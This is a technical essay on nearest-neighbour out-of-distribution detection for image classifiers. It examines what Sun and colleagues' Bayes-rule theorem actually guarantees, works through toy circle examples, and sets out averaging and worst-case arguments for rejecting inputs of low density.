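# Guarantees for nearest-neighbour out-of-distribution detection when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown

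## The detector and the kinds of guarantee it could have

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike a model's training data. Most image classifiers, for example, sort pictures into a fixed list of classes and cannot answer "none of these". Their developers assume that future inputs will come from the same source as the training data. In practice some do not, and models can give confident but misleading answers to those inputs, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

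A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that the classifier should not handle. Nearest-neighbour detectors compare a new input with stored training data and flag it if it lies far from nearly all of that data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proved a theorem about one such detector and wrote that their theory "captures the universality of OOD data". It is not obvious that a proof can cover all unfamiliar inputs, since whoever deploys the detector does not know what they will be.

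A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, assigns every input to one of ten classes. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) lists these as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classifier will assign even a photograph of a house number to one of them. A new photograph from the source of the training data is an in-distribution (ID) input. The house number is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and the distribution that produces such inputs is the out-distribution. The next OOD input could instead be a texture, a landscape or a frame of camera noise.

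### The algorithm

The detector compares pictures by their features rather than pixel by pixel. It uses the trained network without its last layer as an encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called its features. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, each list has 512 numbers.

1. Compute the features of every training picture.
2. Divide each feature vector by its own length, so that every vector has length one, and store the results.
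3. When a new input arrives, compute its features and scale them in the same way.
4. Measure the straight-line distance from the new vector to every stored vector, sort the distances, and read off the k-th smallest. This is the k-th neighbour distance, r_k.
5. Flag the input as OOD if r_k exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from ID data alone. For example, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each of the n reference items to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorts these distances in ascending order, and uses the one at position 0.95n as the threshold. About 95% of ID inputs should then pass.

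The scaling in step 2 matters because ID inputs tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD inputs, and two long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Without scaling, ID inputs can therefore appear far from their own training data. Sun and colleagues found that scaling lowered the share of missed OOD inputs by about 61 percentage points in their ImageNet tests. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which is much larger and has a thousand classes.

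A toy example with two features per input and k = 2 shows the arithmetic. A training input with raw features (4, 3) has length 5, so the detector stores it as (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the detector also stores four other points, three close to this one and one on the far side of the circle. Two new inputs have raw features (12, 5) and (−40, 9), which scale to roughly (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.98, 0.22).

| Stored point | Distance to its own second neighbour | Distance to first new input | Distance to second new input |
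|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.39 | 1.99 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 1.94 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.68 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.90 | 1.96 | 0.22 |

Five points are too few for a 95% rule, so we set the threshold at 0.63, which passes four of the five. The first new input has r_2 = 0.25 and passes. The second has r_2 = 1.68, so the detector flags it. With k = 1 the second input would have passed, because it is right beside the stray point. With a larger k, an input needs more training points nearby to pass. The stray point also fails, although it belongs to the training data.

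### Why a large distance suggests low density

Density is the amount of probability per unit of volume near a point, or per unit of surface area when all vectors have length one. Neighbour distance gives a rough estimate of it. The smallest ball around the new point that reaches its k-th neighbour holds k of the n stored points, a fraction k/n of the data. If the ball has volume V, the estimated density is k/(n × V). Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, study a version with k − 1 in place of k, which is approximately right on average.

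On the toy circle, "volume" means arc length. The arc that reaches the second neighbour of the first new input is about 0.50 long, which gives a density of 2/(5 × 0.50), or 0.8. For the second new input, the arc is about 3.99 long and the density is about 0.1. A larger distance always gives a larger volume and so a lower density. The density estimate is far more sensitive to distance when there are many features. With 512 features, volume in the formula Sun and colleagues use grows as the 511th power of r_k, so a distance 1% larger gives a density about 160 times lower.

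The proofs repeatedly use level sets and the support of the ID distribution. A level set is the set of points where the ID density is at least some chosen value. The support is the smallest closed region that holds all of the distribution's probability. Accepting every input with r_k below a threshold amounts to estimating a level set and accepting the inputs inside it.

The estimate measures the average density over the ball, and Zhao and Lai identify two places where that average is misleading. Near the edge of the support, part of the ball lies outside the support. Far out in the tails, the ball must be large to contain k points, and the density varies widely inside it. Even a perfect estimate would not show how often OOD inputs land at a point, because ID density only describes how often ID inputs land there. If the encoder gives a house number nearly the same features as a typical ship,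 r_k will be small and the detector will accept the house number.

### Where the method came from

The density estimate is much older than deep learning. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry (1965), in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function*, estimated density from the distance to the k-th closest observation, and credited Fix and Hodges with a somewhat similar approach to a special case in 1951. They proved that the estimate converges to the true density wherever that density is positive and continuous, provided k grows with the sample size n while k/n shrinks to zero. Database researchers later used neighbour distance to find outliers. Knorr and Ng (1998) called a point an outlier if too few others lay within a fixed distance of it, which required no prior knowledge of the data's distribution. In 2000 Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers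 from Large Data Sets*, dropped the fixed distance and ranked points by the distance to their k-th neighbour. The move to deep features came around 2018 with Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, which used neighbours in a network's layers to judge how far to trust its predictions. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, scored images by their average squared distance to the k nearest stored features of a pretrained network. Sun and colleagues presented theirs as the first study to show that neighbour distance works for OOD detection, though Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already scored OOD inputs by neighbour distance, averaged over several layers. The method remains a standard point of comparison. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) includes it with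 cosine distance, which puts neighbours in the same order as straight-line distance when all vectors have length one.

### Counting the errors

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags an ID input, and it misses when it lets an OOD input through. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs flagged, the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other.

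Papers on OOD detection mostly report two summary figures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) defines AUROC as the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Both figures measure one detector against one collection of OOD inputs, and a different collection can give very different results.

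FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", has two meanings in the literature. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is a missed OOD input. Sun and colleagues do the same, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, follow the usual statistical convention, in which a false positive is a false alarm, or type 1 error. Their FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but switch between the two meanings without explanation. An FPR95 of 30% can therefore mean that the detector misses 30% of OOD inputs or that it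 flags 30% of ID inputs. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Neither figure depends on the OOD fraction ε, the share of test inputs that are OOD, but ε matters to anyone who has to act on the flags. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, ε is 1%, and FPR95 is 30%. The detector catches 70 of the 100 OOD inputs and also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about seven flags in eight are false alarms.

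### What a theorem could guarantee

"The detector has a guarantee" can mean at least four things, and they differ in how much they require of the out-distribution.

A theorem may show that the detector makes the best possible decision under an assumed model of where ID and OOD inputs fall. Sun and colleagues' theorem is of this type. Such a result is only as good as the model. It also does not limit the error rates, because even the best rule makes many mistakes where ID and OOD inputs overlap heavily.

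A more modest goal is to rank points correctly by density. Bahri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a point of clearly higher ID density has a smaller r_k than a point of clearly lower density. The proof assumes some smoothness of the ID density and nothing about the out-distribution, so it does not establish whether OOD inputs fall where the ID density is low. If OOD inputs have the same distribution as ID inputs, the ranking can be perfect and AUROC will still be 50%.

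Most users presumably want a guaranteed detection rate, meaning that the detector will catch at least a stated share of OOD inputs. Such a guarantee must depend in some way on the out-distribution. Bahri and colleagues obtain detection of every OOD input by defining OOD as lying outside the support of the ID distribution. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, place almost no constraint on the shape of the anomalous distribution, but they assume that its support does not overlap with that of the normal distribution. These are substantial assumptions, because a blurred photograph of a cat may come from a new source and still land among the ID features.

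A guarantee on the false alarm rate concerns only ID inputs, so it can hold whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025), for example, gives a nearest-neighbour test on deep features that controls the probability of a false detection. But such a guarantee does not ensure that the detector catches OOD inputs. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of everything at random has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, yet it misses 95% of OOD inputs.

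### Three meanings of "assumption-free"

Sun and colleagues list "distributional assumption free" and "OOD-agnostic" among the method's advantages. Both fairly describe the algorithm, but they concern different parts of it, and neither determines what the theorem assumes.

The algorithm fits no parametric model, which is an advantage over the well-known Mahalanobis detector. That detector models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution and measures distance to the class centres. Sun and colleagues tested their features for normality and found that the classes did not follow Gaussian distributions.

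The threshold uses no OOD data, and the choice of k uses no real test outliers. But Sun and colleagues chose k with a validation method from Hendrycks and colleagues that relies on made-up outliers, such as random noise, averages of two training pictures, and pictures cut into sixteen patches and shuffled. The choice of k therefore depends on some assumption about what outliers look like.

In the strongest sense, being free of assumptions means that the theorem restricts no distribution. An algorithm can be free of assumptions in both of the other senses even when the proof about it assumes a very specific distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Sun and colleagues' proof assumes that OOD inputs have uniform density outside the region where ID inputs are dense and zero density inside it.

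## The proof that thresholding neighbour distance matches a Bayes rule

Theorem 6.1 of Sun and colleagues states that, for a particular choice of threshold, the detector makes the same decisions as a Bayes rule whose probabilities are estimated from the training features. The detector accepts an input if r_k is small enough, while the Bayes rule accepts it if the estimated probability that it is ID is high enough.

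### The mixture and the Bayes rule

The detector receives a stream of test inputs, of which a share ε are OOD. If P_in and P_out are the distributions of ID and OOD features, the distribution of the whole stream is

P = εP_out + (1 − ε)P_in.

Sun and colleagues take this mixture from Huber's 1964 work on robust estimation. With p_in and p_out for the two densities, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an input with features z is ID, called the posterior:

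p(ID | z) = (1 − ε)p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)p_in(z) + εp_out(z)].

Suppose ε is 0.1, and at some point the ID density is 0.05 and the OOD density is 0.2. The posterior probability that an input there is ID is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.02), or about 0.69. The OOD density is four times the ID density, but OOD inputs are rare enough overall that the input is still probably ID.

The Bayes rule accepts an input if its posterior is at least β. Setting β to 0.5 minimises the total share of wrong decisions. A user who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should set β to 0.9.

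None of this is usable without p_out, which is unknown. Sun and colleagues model it as a constant c0 wherever p_in is below some level c1, and as zero elsewhere, because they have no strong prior information about OOD inputs. Since the OOD density must integrate to one, c0 must equal one divided by the surface area of the region where p_in is below c1.

### From posterior to distance

The ID density is also unknown, so the proof uses the neighbour estimate k/(n × V). Feature vectors of length one with m components lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions. The patch that reaches the k-th neighbour therefore has an area V of about c_b r_k^(m−1), where c_b is a constant, and the estimate becomes

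p̂_in(z) = k / (c_b n r_k^(m−1)).

Hats mark estimates. The threshold follows in a few lines. Take a point where the estimated OOD density is ĉ0.

1. The Bayes rule accepts if (1 − ε)p̂_in ≥ β[(1 − ε)p̂_in + εĉ0].
2. Moving the p̂_in terms to one side gives (1 − β)(1 − ε)p̂_in ≥ βεĉ0.
3. So the rule accepts if p̂_in ≥ t, where t = βεĉ0 / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].
4. Substituting the density estimate gives k / (c_b n r_k^(m−1)) ≥ t.
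5. Solving for the distance gives r_k ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (βε c_b n ĉ0)]^(1/(m−1)).

That leaves the points where the estimated OOD density is zero. Their posterior is 1, so the Bayes rule accepts them at any distance. If some of them lay beyond the threshold in step 5, the two rules would disagree. Sun and colleagues rule this out by putting the cut-off of the estimated OOD density at t itself:

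p̂_out(z) = ĉ0 if p̂_in(z) < t, and zero otherwise.

By the theorem, r_k is within the threshold from step 5 exactly when the posterior estimated with this p̂_out is at least β.

### A worked example on a circle

With two features per input (m = 2), the sphere is a circle and the exponent 1/(m − 1) is 1, so we can calculate the threshold without taking a root. A short arc that extends a distance r on both sides of a point is about 2r long, so c_b = 2. Let n = 1,000, k = 10, β = 0.5 and ĉ0 = 0.2.

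If ε is 0.1, the threshold is (0.5 × 0.9 × 10)/(0.5 × 0.1 × 2 × 1,000 × 0.2), which is 0.225. If ε is 0.5, the same formula gives 0.025. The corresponding density cut-offs t are 0.022 and 0.2. The results for three inputs at different distances from their tenth neighbour are as follows.

| r_10 | Estimated ID density | Posterior if ε = 0.1 | Posterior if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 (accept) | 1 (accept) |
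| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 (accept) | 0.20 (flag) |
| 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.43 (flag) | 0.08 (flag) |

The middle input has the same features and neighbours in both columns. Only the assumed share of OOD inputs differs, and this reverses the decision. The posterior also jumps from close to β just below the cut-off to 1 at the cut-off, because p̂_out drops to zero there.

Raising either of the other two constants also lowers the threshold. On the circle, doubling ĉ0 halves it, and raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping ε at 0.1 lowers it to 0.025, the value that ε = 0.5 gave with equal costs. The threshold depends on the three constants only through (1 − β)(1 − ε)/(βεĉ0), so a detector's threshold doesn't determine their individual values.

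### Why the equality holds for any sample

The published proof runs in the opposite direction from the derivation above. It starts from the detector's rule, rewritten as

ε c_b n ĉ0 r_k^(m−1) ≤ (1 − ε)k(1 − β)/β.

It then multiplies the left side by an indicator that equals 1 when this inequality fails and 0 when it holds. This never alters a decision. If the inequality fails, the left side does not change, and if it holds, the left side becomes zero and the inequality still holds. The inequality fails exactly when p̂_in is below t, so ĉ0 times the indicator is the p̂_out defined above. Substituting p̂_out for this product and rearranging gives the posterior.

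Sun and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the cut-off in p̂_out is "chosen to satisfy the theorem". In their original model, c1 was a property of the data, the density below which OOD inputs start to appear. In the proof, they replace it with t, which depends on the user's β and on guesses at ε and c0.

The equality is therefore algebraic. It holds for every sample, including very small ones and samples from the wrong source, and for features from an untrained network. The earlier toy detector, with k = 2 and a threshold of 0.63, satisfies it even though its five stored points give almost no information about the density on a circle. With β = 0.5 and ĉ0 = 0.2, the detector matches the estimated Bayes rule for ε of about 0.61.

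The equality holds even if the formula for area is inaccurate, because both sides contain the same density estimate. In the toy example, the arc reaching a distance of 1.68 on each side was 3.99 long, while 2r gives 3.36, so the density estimate is wrong by the ratio of those lengths.

Setting p̂_out to zero on part of the sphere doesn't affect the decisions either. If p̂_out were ĉ0 over the whole sphere, steps 1 to 5 would apply everywhere and give the same threshold. The proof also doesn't show that p̂_out integrates to one, as a probability density must.

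### The estimated rule and the true one

A plug-in rule substitutes an estimated posterior for the true one. When β = 0.5, its error rate exceeds that of the Bayes rule by at most twice the average error in the estimated posterior, a standard inequality given in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007). If the estimate is off by 0.05 on average, the plug-in rule makes at most ten more mistakes per hundred inputs than the best possible rule.

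Getting from Theorem 6.1 to a statement about real errors requires this inequality or something like it. The average error in the posterior has to shrink, which requires p̂_in to converge to p_in. Sun and colleagues state a convergence rate for p̂_in, which they attribute to Zhao and Lai, but the proof of the theorem does not use it. Convergence of p̂_in is also not sufficient, because the posterior also contains ε, ĉ0 and the cut-off, and more ID training data will not correct a wrong guess at those.

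To illustrate the size of the problem, consider an invented ID distribution on a circle of circumference about 6.28, split into three arcs with constant density on each. If c1 is 0.2, OOD inputs are spread evenly over the two sparser arcs. Those arcs have a combined length of 5, so the true c0 is 1/5, or 0.2.

| Arc | Length | ID density | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
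| Dense | 1.28 | 0.66 | 85% | 0% |
| Middle | 2 | 0.05 | 10% | 40% |
| Sparse | 3 | 0.017 | 5% | 60% |

Suppose the true ε is 0.1, β is 0.5, and there is enough training data to make p̂_in essentially exact. The true Bayes rule flags only the sparse arc. It raises false alarms on 5% of ID inputs and misses 40% of OOD inputs, so 8.5% of its decisions are wrong. Someone who guesses that ε is 0.5 gets a cut-off of 0.2 and flags the middle arc too. That detector catches every OOD input but flags 15% of ID inputs, so 13.5% of its decisions are wrong. Both detectors satisfy Theorem 6.1, each with its own ε, and more data would not narrow the gap of five percentage points between their error rates.

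Replacing c1 with t causes a separate problem, even when ε and c0 are known exactly. Under the model, no OOD inputs fall where p_in is at least c1, so the true Bayes rule accepts every input there. Its density cut-off is therefore the smaller of c1 and t, while the detector's is always t. The two rules agree when t is below c1, but when t is above c1, the detector wrongly flags inputs where p_in is between c1 and t.

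This case arises for values of β that Sun and colleagues allow. In a footnote, they say that β need not be 0.5 and that any value above (1 − ε)c1/[(1 − ε)c1 + εc0] will do, provided εc0 is at least (1 − ε)c1. That is right for the true Bayes rule, since all those values of β lead to the same decisions. But at that bound t equals c1, so every β above it puts t above c1. On the invented circle with ε = 0.5, the bound is 0.5. At β = 0.9 the true Bayes rule still accepts the dense arc, which contains 85% of ID inputs. The detector's cut-off t has risen to 1.8, above the ID density everywhere on the circle, so with an exact density estimate the detector flags everything. The detector still matches the estimated Bayes rule, because p̂_out now covers the dense arc too, but p̂_out then totals about 1.26 and so is not a probability distribution. A user could fix this by estimating c1 separately, but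 that requires knowing where OOD inputs begin.

### Almost any threshold is optimal for some guess

The formula can also be solved for ε. For a threshold T, with β = 0.5,

ε = k / (k + c_b n ĉ0 T^(m−1)).

Any positive T gives a value of ε strictly between 0 and 1, so every detector of this type is the estimated Bayes rule for some guess at ε and c0. In the first circle example, with n = 1,000, a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.2, and a threshold of 1 corresponds to ε of about 0.024. Theorem 6.1 therefore cannot help anyone choose between thresholds unless they have some independent idea of ε and c0.

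The result underlying the theorem predates it and does not depend on neighbour distances. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, compared the density of normal data with that of a known reference distribution, which represents the anomalies. They proved that, when both kinds of error count equally, accepting points where the ratio of normal to reference density exceeds ρ is the best classifier for a mixture in which a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the inputs are normal. In the circle example, the cut-offs of 0.022 and 0.2 are 1/9 and 1 times the OOD density of 0.2, so the formula gives the correct normal shares of 0.9 and 0.5.

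Steinwart and colleagues concluded that the reference distribution and the level ρ together form a model of the anomalies. They also observed that k-nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly use a uniform reference distribution. On this view, a user who sets a threshold on r_k is assuming something about unfamiliar inputs, even if they chose the threshold without any OOD data.

With many features, the implied guess can be absurd. When m is 512, step 5 takes a 511th root, so the threshold barely depends on ε. Moving ε from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold by about 0.4%, and moving it from 0.001 to 0.999 lowers it by less than 3%. A threshold 10% larger than the one for ε = 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 10^21 to one that an input is ID. These figures assume that the features vary in all 511 directions on the sphere, and they would be less extreme if the effective number of directions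 were smaller. Still, a threshold chosen on other grounds seems unlikely to match an ε that anyone believes.

### The threshold people use

In practice the threshold comes from the 95% rule on ID data. The version of the algorithm in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, for instance, does not take ε, β or ĉ0 as inputs.

On the invented circle, the 95% threshold flags the sparse arc, which holds the remaining 5% of ID inputs. Its false alarm rate is 5% and its miss rate is 40% for every ε, but the share of wrong decisions depends on ε, and so does the lowest achievable share.

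| True ε | Wrong decisions, 95% threshold | Wrong decisions, true Bayes rule | What the Bayes rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.35% | 1% | Nothing |
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 8.5% | Sparse arc |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 7.5% | Sparse and middle arcs |

The 95% threshold is optimal at ε = 0.1 only because of the numbers chosen for this example. When OOD inputs are very rare, the rule that makes the fewest errors accepts every input, which makes it useless as a detector. Most users would presumably respond by raising β, since they care more about misses than false alarms. But the threshold would then depend on how much worse they judge a miss to be, which the 95% convention does not take into account.

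A better defence of the convention does not depend on ε. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two known distributions. By this lemma, ranking inputs by the ratio p_out/p_in gives the highest detection rate at every false alarm rate. The posterior probability of being OOD always rises with this ratio, so changing ε moves the cut-off but does not change the ranking. If p_out is constant, the ratio is a constant divided by p_in, so ranking by low ID density is the best possible ranking.

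The same holds for Sun and colleagues' model, in which p_out is zero in the dense region, because inputs there have the highest ID density and are already the last to be flagged. On the invented circle, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can flag the sparse arc and catch 60% of OOD inputs. Flagging half of the middle arc would cause as many false alarms and catch only 20%. So, given the uniform model and an accurate density estimate, the 95% threshold detects as many OOD inputs as any rule on the same features could at that false alarm rate. This result is more useful than Theorem 6.1 for someone who sets thresholds in the usual way, but it depends just as much on the uniform model, and 60% may not be a satisfactory detection rate.

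### What Sun and colleagues claim for the theorem

In the section containing the theorem, Sun and colleagues correctly claim that the detector rejects inputs in the same way as "the estimated Bayesian binary decision function". In their list of contributions, however, they omit "estimated" and describe the detector as equivalent to "the Bayes optimal estimator", which the theorem shows only with the further conditions on p̂_in and the constants.

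They describe their goal as analysing the detector's average performance while being "OOD-agnostic and training-agnostic". The theorem is training-agnostic because it refers to the encoder only through the features it produces, so it covers any architecture and any training loss. But since the equality would hold for any features, the theorem cannot show that one encoder separates ID from OOD inputs better than another.

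The term "OOD-agnostic" is right in the sense that the theorem needs no sample of OOD data, but the formula for the threshold still contains ε and ĉ0, which are both facts about OOD inputs. Average performance most naturally means an average over OOD inputs spread evenly outside the dense region. Sun and colleagues regard this as a complement to their experiments, which can only use a finite collection of OOD datasets. But the theorem gives no error rate, average or otherwise. Results like that of Järve and colleagues come closer to a guarantee about average performance, since they compare the detector's ranking with all other rankings.

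The theorem has since reappeared unchanged. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023), the first author's doctoral dissertation, repeats the statement and the proof, including the remark about how the cut-off is chosen. In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the theorem as a lemma. Their detector collects suspicious features during testing and compares later inputs with both these features and the training data. They argue that if enough of the collected features are truly OOD, the added comparison raises the estimated posterior above the one in Theorem 6.1. However, p̂_out is zero and the posterior is already 1 for any input the original detector accepts, so the posterior can rise only for inputs that detector flags. Yang and colleagues refer to the usual 95% convention for their own detector's threshold.

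## Why the proof models unfamiliar inputs as uniform

Sun and colleagues briefly justify the uniform density in their proof by saying that OOD inputs "can arise universally outside ID data". They therefore treat an OOD input as equally likely to appear anywhere outside the high-density ID region.

The uniform assumption is hard to believe as a description of any actual collection of OOD inputs. Drawing the pixel values of a small colour picture uniformly produces television static and practically never a house number. Uniformity over features is also doubtful, because house numbers resemble one another, so an encoder will probably put them in a few clusters and leave most of the feature sphere empty. However, older arguments for flagging low-density inputs do not require any single out-distribution to be uniform, and they make a better case than the equal-chance remark does.

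### Averaging over many possible out-distributions

Someone deploying a detector might have many candidate out-distributions in mind without knowing which will occur. If the detector flags a region R of feature space, its detection rate under a candidate Q is Q(R). The expected detection rate is the average of these rates, weighted by the plausibility of each candidate. It equals Q̄(R), where Q̄ is the average of the candidates with the same weights. If Q̄ is uniform, the expected detection rate is R's share of the total volume.

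The uniform distribution describes the user's ignorance of where the OOD inputs will fall, so the inputs themselves need not be uniform. Each candidate distribution for them can be a tight cluster, provided the user has no idea where the cluster will be.

On this view, the best detector with a 5% false alarm rate flags as much volume as possible, so it accepts the smallest region that holds 95% of ID inputs. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) defines such regions in general. If P is the ID distribution and μ measures volume, the minimum-volume set of mass α is the set G with the smallest μ(G) among all sets with P(G) ≥ α.

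Minimum-volume sets are essentially density level sets. If a detector accepts a sparse patch and flags a dense one containing the same share of ID inputs, swapping the two shrinks the accepted region without changing the share of ID inputs it holds. No such swap is possible once the ID density at every accepted point is at least as high as at every flagged point. The averaging argument therefore leads to a threshold on ID density, which a threshold on r_k approximates.

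On the invented circle, flagging either the sparse arc or half of the middle arc gives a 5% false-alarm rate, but the sparse arc covers 48% of the circumference and half of the middle arc covers 16%.

Scott and Nowak prefer to specify the mass α rather than a density level, because multiplying μ by a constant changes every density level but not the minimum-volume set. The usual 95% rule has the same advantage over the threshold formula in Theorem 6.1.

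The argument's weakness is that no one will observe the expected rate. If each candidate is a very tight cluster, the detector on the circle catches nearly all OOD inputs in about 48% of cases and nearly none in the rest. Most users will meet only one or a few out-distributions, and they cannot tell from the average which kind of case they are in.

### Out-distributions for which a density threshold is the best rule

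Scott and Nowak note that if μ is a probability distribution, a minimum-volume set is also the acceptance region of the most powerful test of P against μ, meaning the test with the highest detection rate at a given false alarm rate. For an ID density p and a known OOD density q, ranking inputs by q/p achieves that highest rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The best test depends on the out-distribution only through the order of the ratios q_i/p_i, where q_i and p_i are the OOD and ID probabilities of event i. The same test can therefore be the best one against many different out-distributions. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, explain this with an investment analogy. The detector has a budget of false alarms, and flagging event i spends p_i of it for a return of q_i. An investor who knows the order of the returns per dollar can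 invest optimally without knowing the returns.

Suppose that q/p never increases as p increases. Then flagging inputs from lowest p to highest is the right order for every such q. To see why, let R be the region where p is below some cut-off, and let S be any other region with no more false alarms than R.

1. Because q/p never increases with p, there is a number c such that q is at least cp inside R and at most cp outside it.
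2. The part of R outside S therefore has an OOD probability of at least c times its ID probability. For the part of S outside R, the OOD probability is at most c times the ID probability.
3. R has at least as much ID probability as S, so the part of R outside S has at least as much ID probability as the part of S outside R.
4. So R catches at least as many OOD inputs as S.

The condition holds for a constant q, for Sun and colleagues' version with zero density in the dense region, and for any mixture of the uniform and ID distributions. It also allows q to rise with p, as long as q rises less than proportionally. If q is proportional to the square root of p, 56% of OOD inputs on the invented circle fall in the dense arc and 21% in the sparse one. A detector that flags the sparse arc then catches only that 21%, but no other rule on the same features catches more with 5% false alarms.

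This is a much weaker assumption than uniformity. OOD inputs may overlap heavily with ID inputs, as long as they are less concentrated in the same places. But real collections probably break this condition quite often. If all OOD inputs were spread evenly over the middle arc, the detector that flags the sparse arc would catch none of them, while one that flags half of the middle arc would catch half and wrongly flag the same share of ID inputs. Any cluster of OOD inputs that leaves sparser regions empty causes this problem.

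*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) uses the lemma to show that when ID inputs (with density p) and OOD inputs (with density q) overlap, a deliberately wrong density model proportional to p/q can detect OOD inputs better than the true p. A more accurate estimate of ID density therefore does not necessarily give a better detector.

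*Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (Zhao and Saligrama, 2009) applied this reasoning to neighbour distances thirteen years before Theorem 6.1. Its score for a new input is the share of training points whose k-th neighbour distance is at least as large as the new input's. In the toy example, the new input with r_2 = 0.25 gets a score of 1, because all five stored points are farther than that from their second neighbours. The input with r_2 = 1.68 gets 0.2, because only the stray point is at least that far from its second neighbour. The detector flags any input whose score is at most the chosen false alarm rate.

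Zhao and Saligrama show that, under smoothness conditions, the score converges to a p-value based on q/p, with q uniform. This p-value is the probability that an ID input has a ratio at least as high as the new input's. Thresholding it gives the most powerful test. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) shows that the points whose p-value is at least 0.05 form the minimum-volume set of mass 0.95.

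In their abstract, Zhao and Saligrama call the detector "uniformly most powerful", meaning that it is the best test whatever the proportions of q and P in the anomaly distribution, but q itself has to be known. They say in a footnote that if q is not uniform, the score must be modified to include q as well as the distances. The plain neighbour score is therefore the version for a uniform q.

### Choosing for the worst case

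Perhaps a cautious user should prepare for the worst out-distribution instead of averaging. *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) treats detection as a game between two players. The detector's designer knows P exactly and chooses which inputs to flag, subject to a limit on false alarms. An opponent then chooses the out-distribution from an allowed set and tries to get as many inputs accepted as possible.

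If the opponent may choose any distribution, it can put all the OOD inputs on a point that the detector accepts, which makes the detection rate zero. A designer who flags 5% of all inputs at random gets a detection rate of 5%. A low-density rule is optimal among rules that do not randomise, but only because they all have a worst-case detection rate of zero.

The opponent must be limited, and El-Yaniv and Nisenson work out which limits make low-density rejection optimal among non-randomised rules. Roughly, the opponent must be at least as free to put probability on rare events as on common ones. If one event is less probable than another under P, and an allowed Q favours the more probable one, then another allowed distribution must favour the less probable one by at least as much and leave the probabilities of all other events unchanged. A further condition lets the opponent swap the probabilities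 that Q assigns to events that are equally likely under P.

The paper's counterexample shows that the low-density rule can catch fewer OOD inputs than another rule when those inputs aren't uniform. Three events have ID probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and the false-alarm limit is 0.1, so the designer can flag either the first event or the second but not both. The low-density rule flags the first because it has the lowest ID probability. If the only allowed out-distribution gives the events probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, that rule catches 1% of OOD inputs, while flagging the second event would catch 2%.

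An opponent like this is realistic in security. El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that an intruder who has watched legitimate users would imitate their common behaviour, and might concentrate on it even more than they do. Rejecting low-density inputs is then a poor choice, and against some opponents it is close to the worst one.

For continuous features, their condition compares two separate regions with the same ID probability but different volumes. If an allowed Q favours the smaller region, another allowed distribution must favour the larger one by at least as much. Volume plays the same role as in the averaging argument. Taken together, the distributions available to the opponent must not favour small, dense regions, but none of them has to be uniform.

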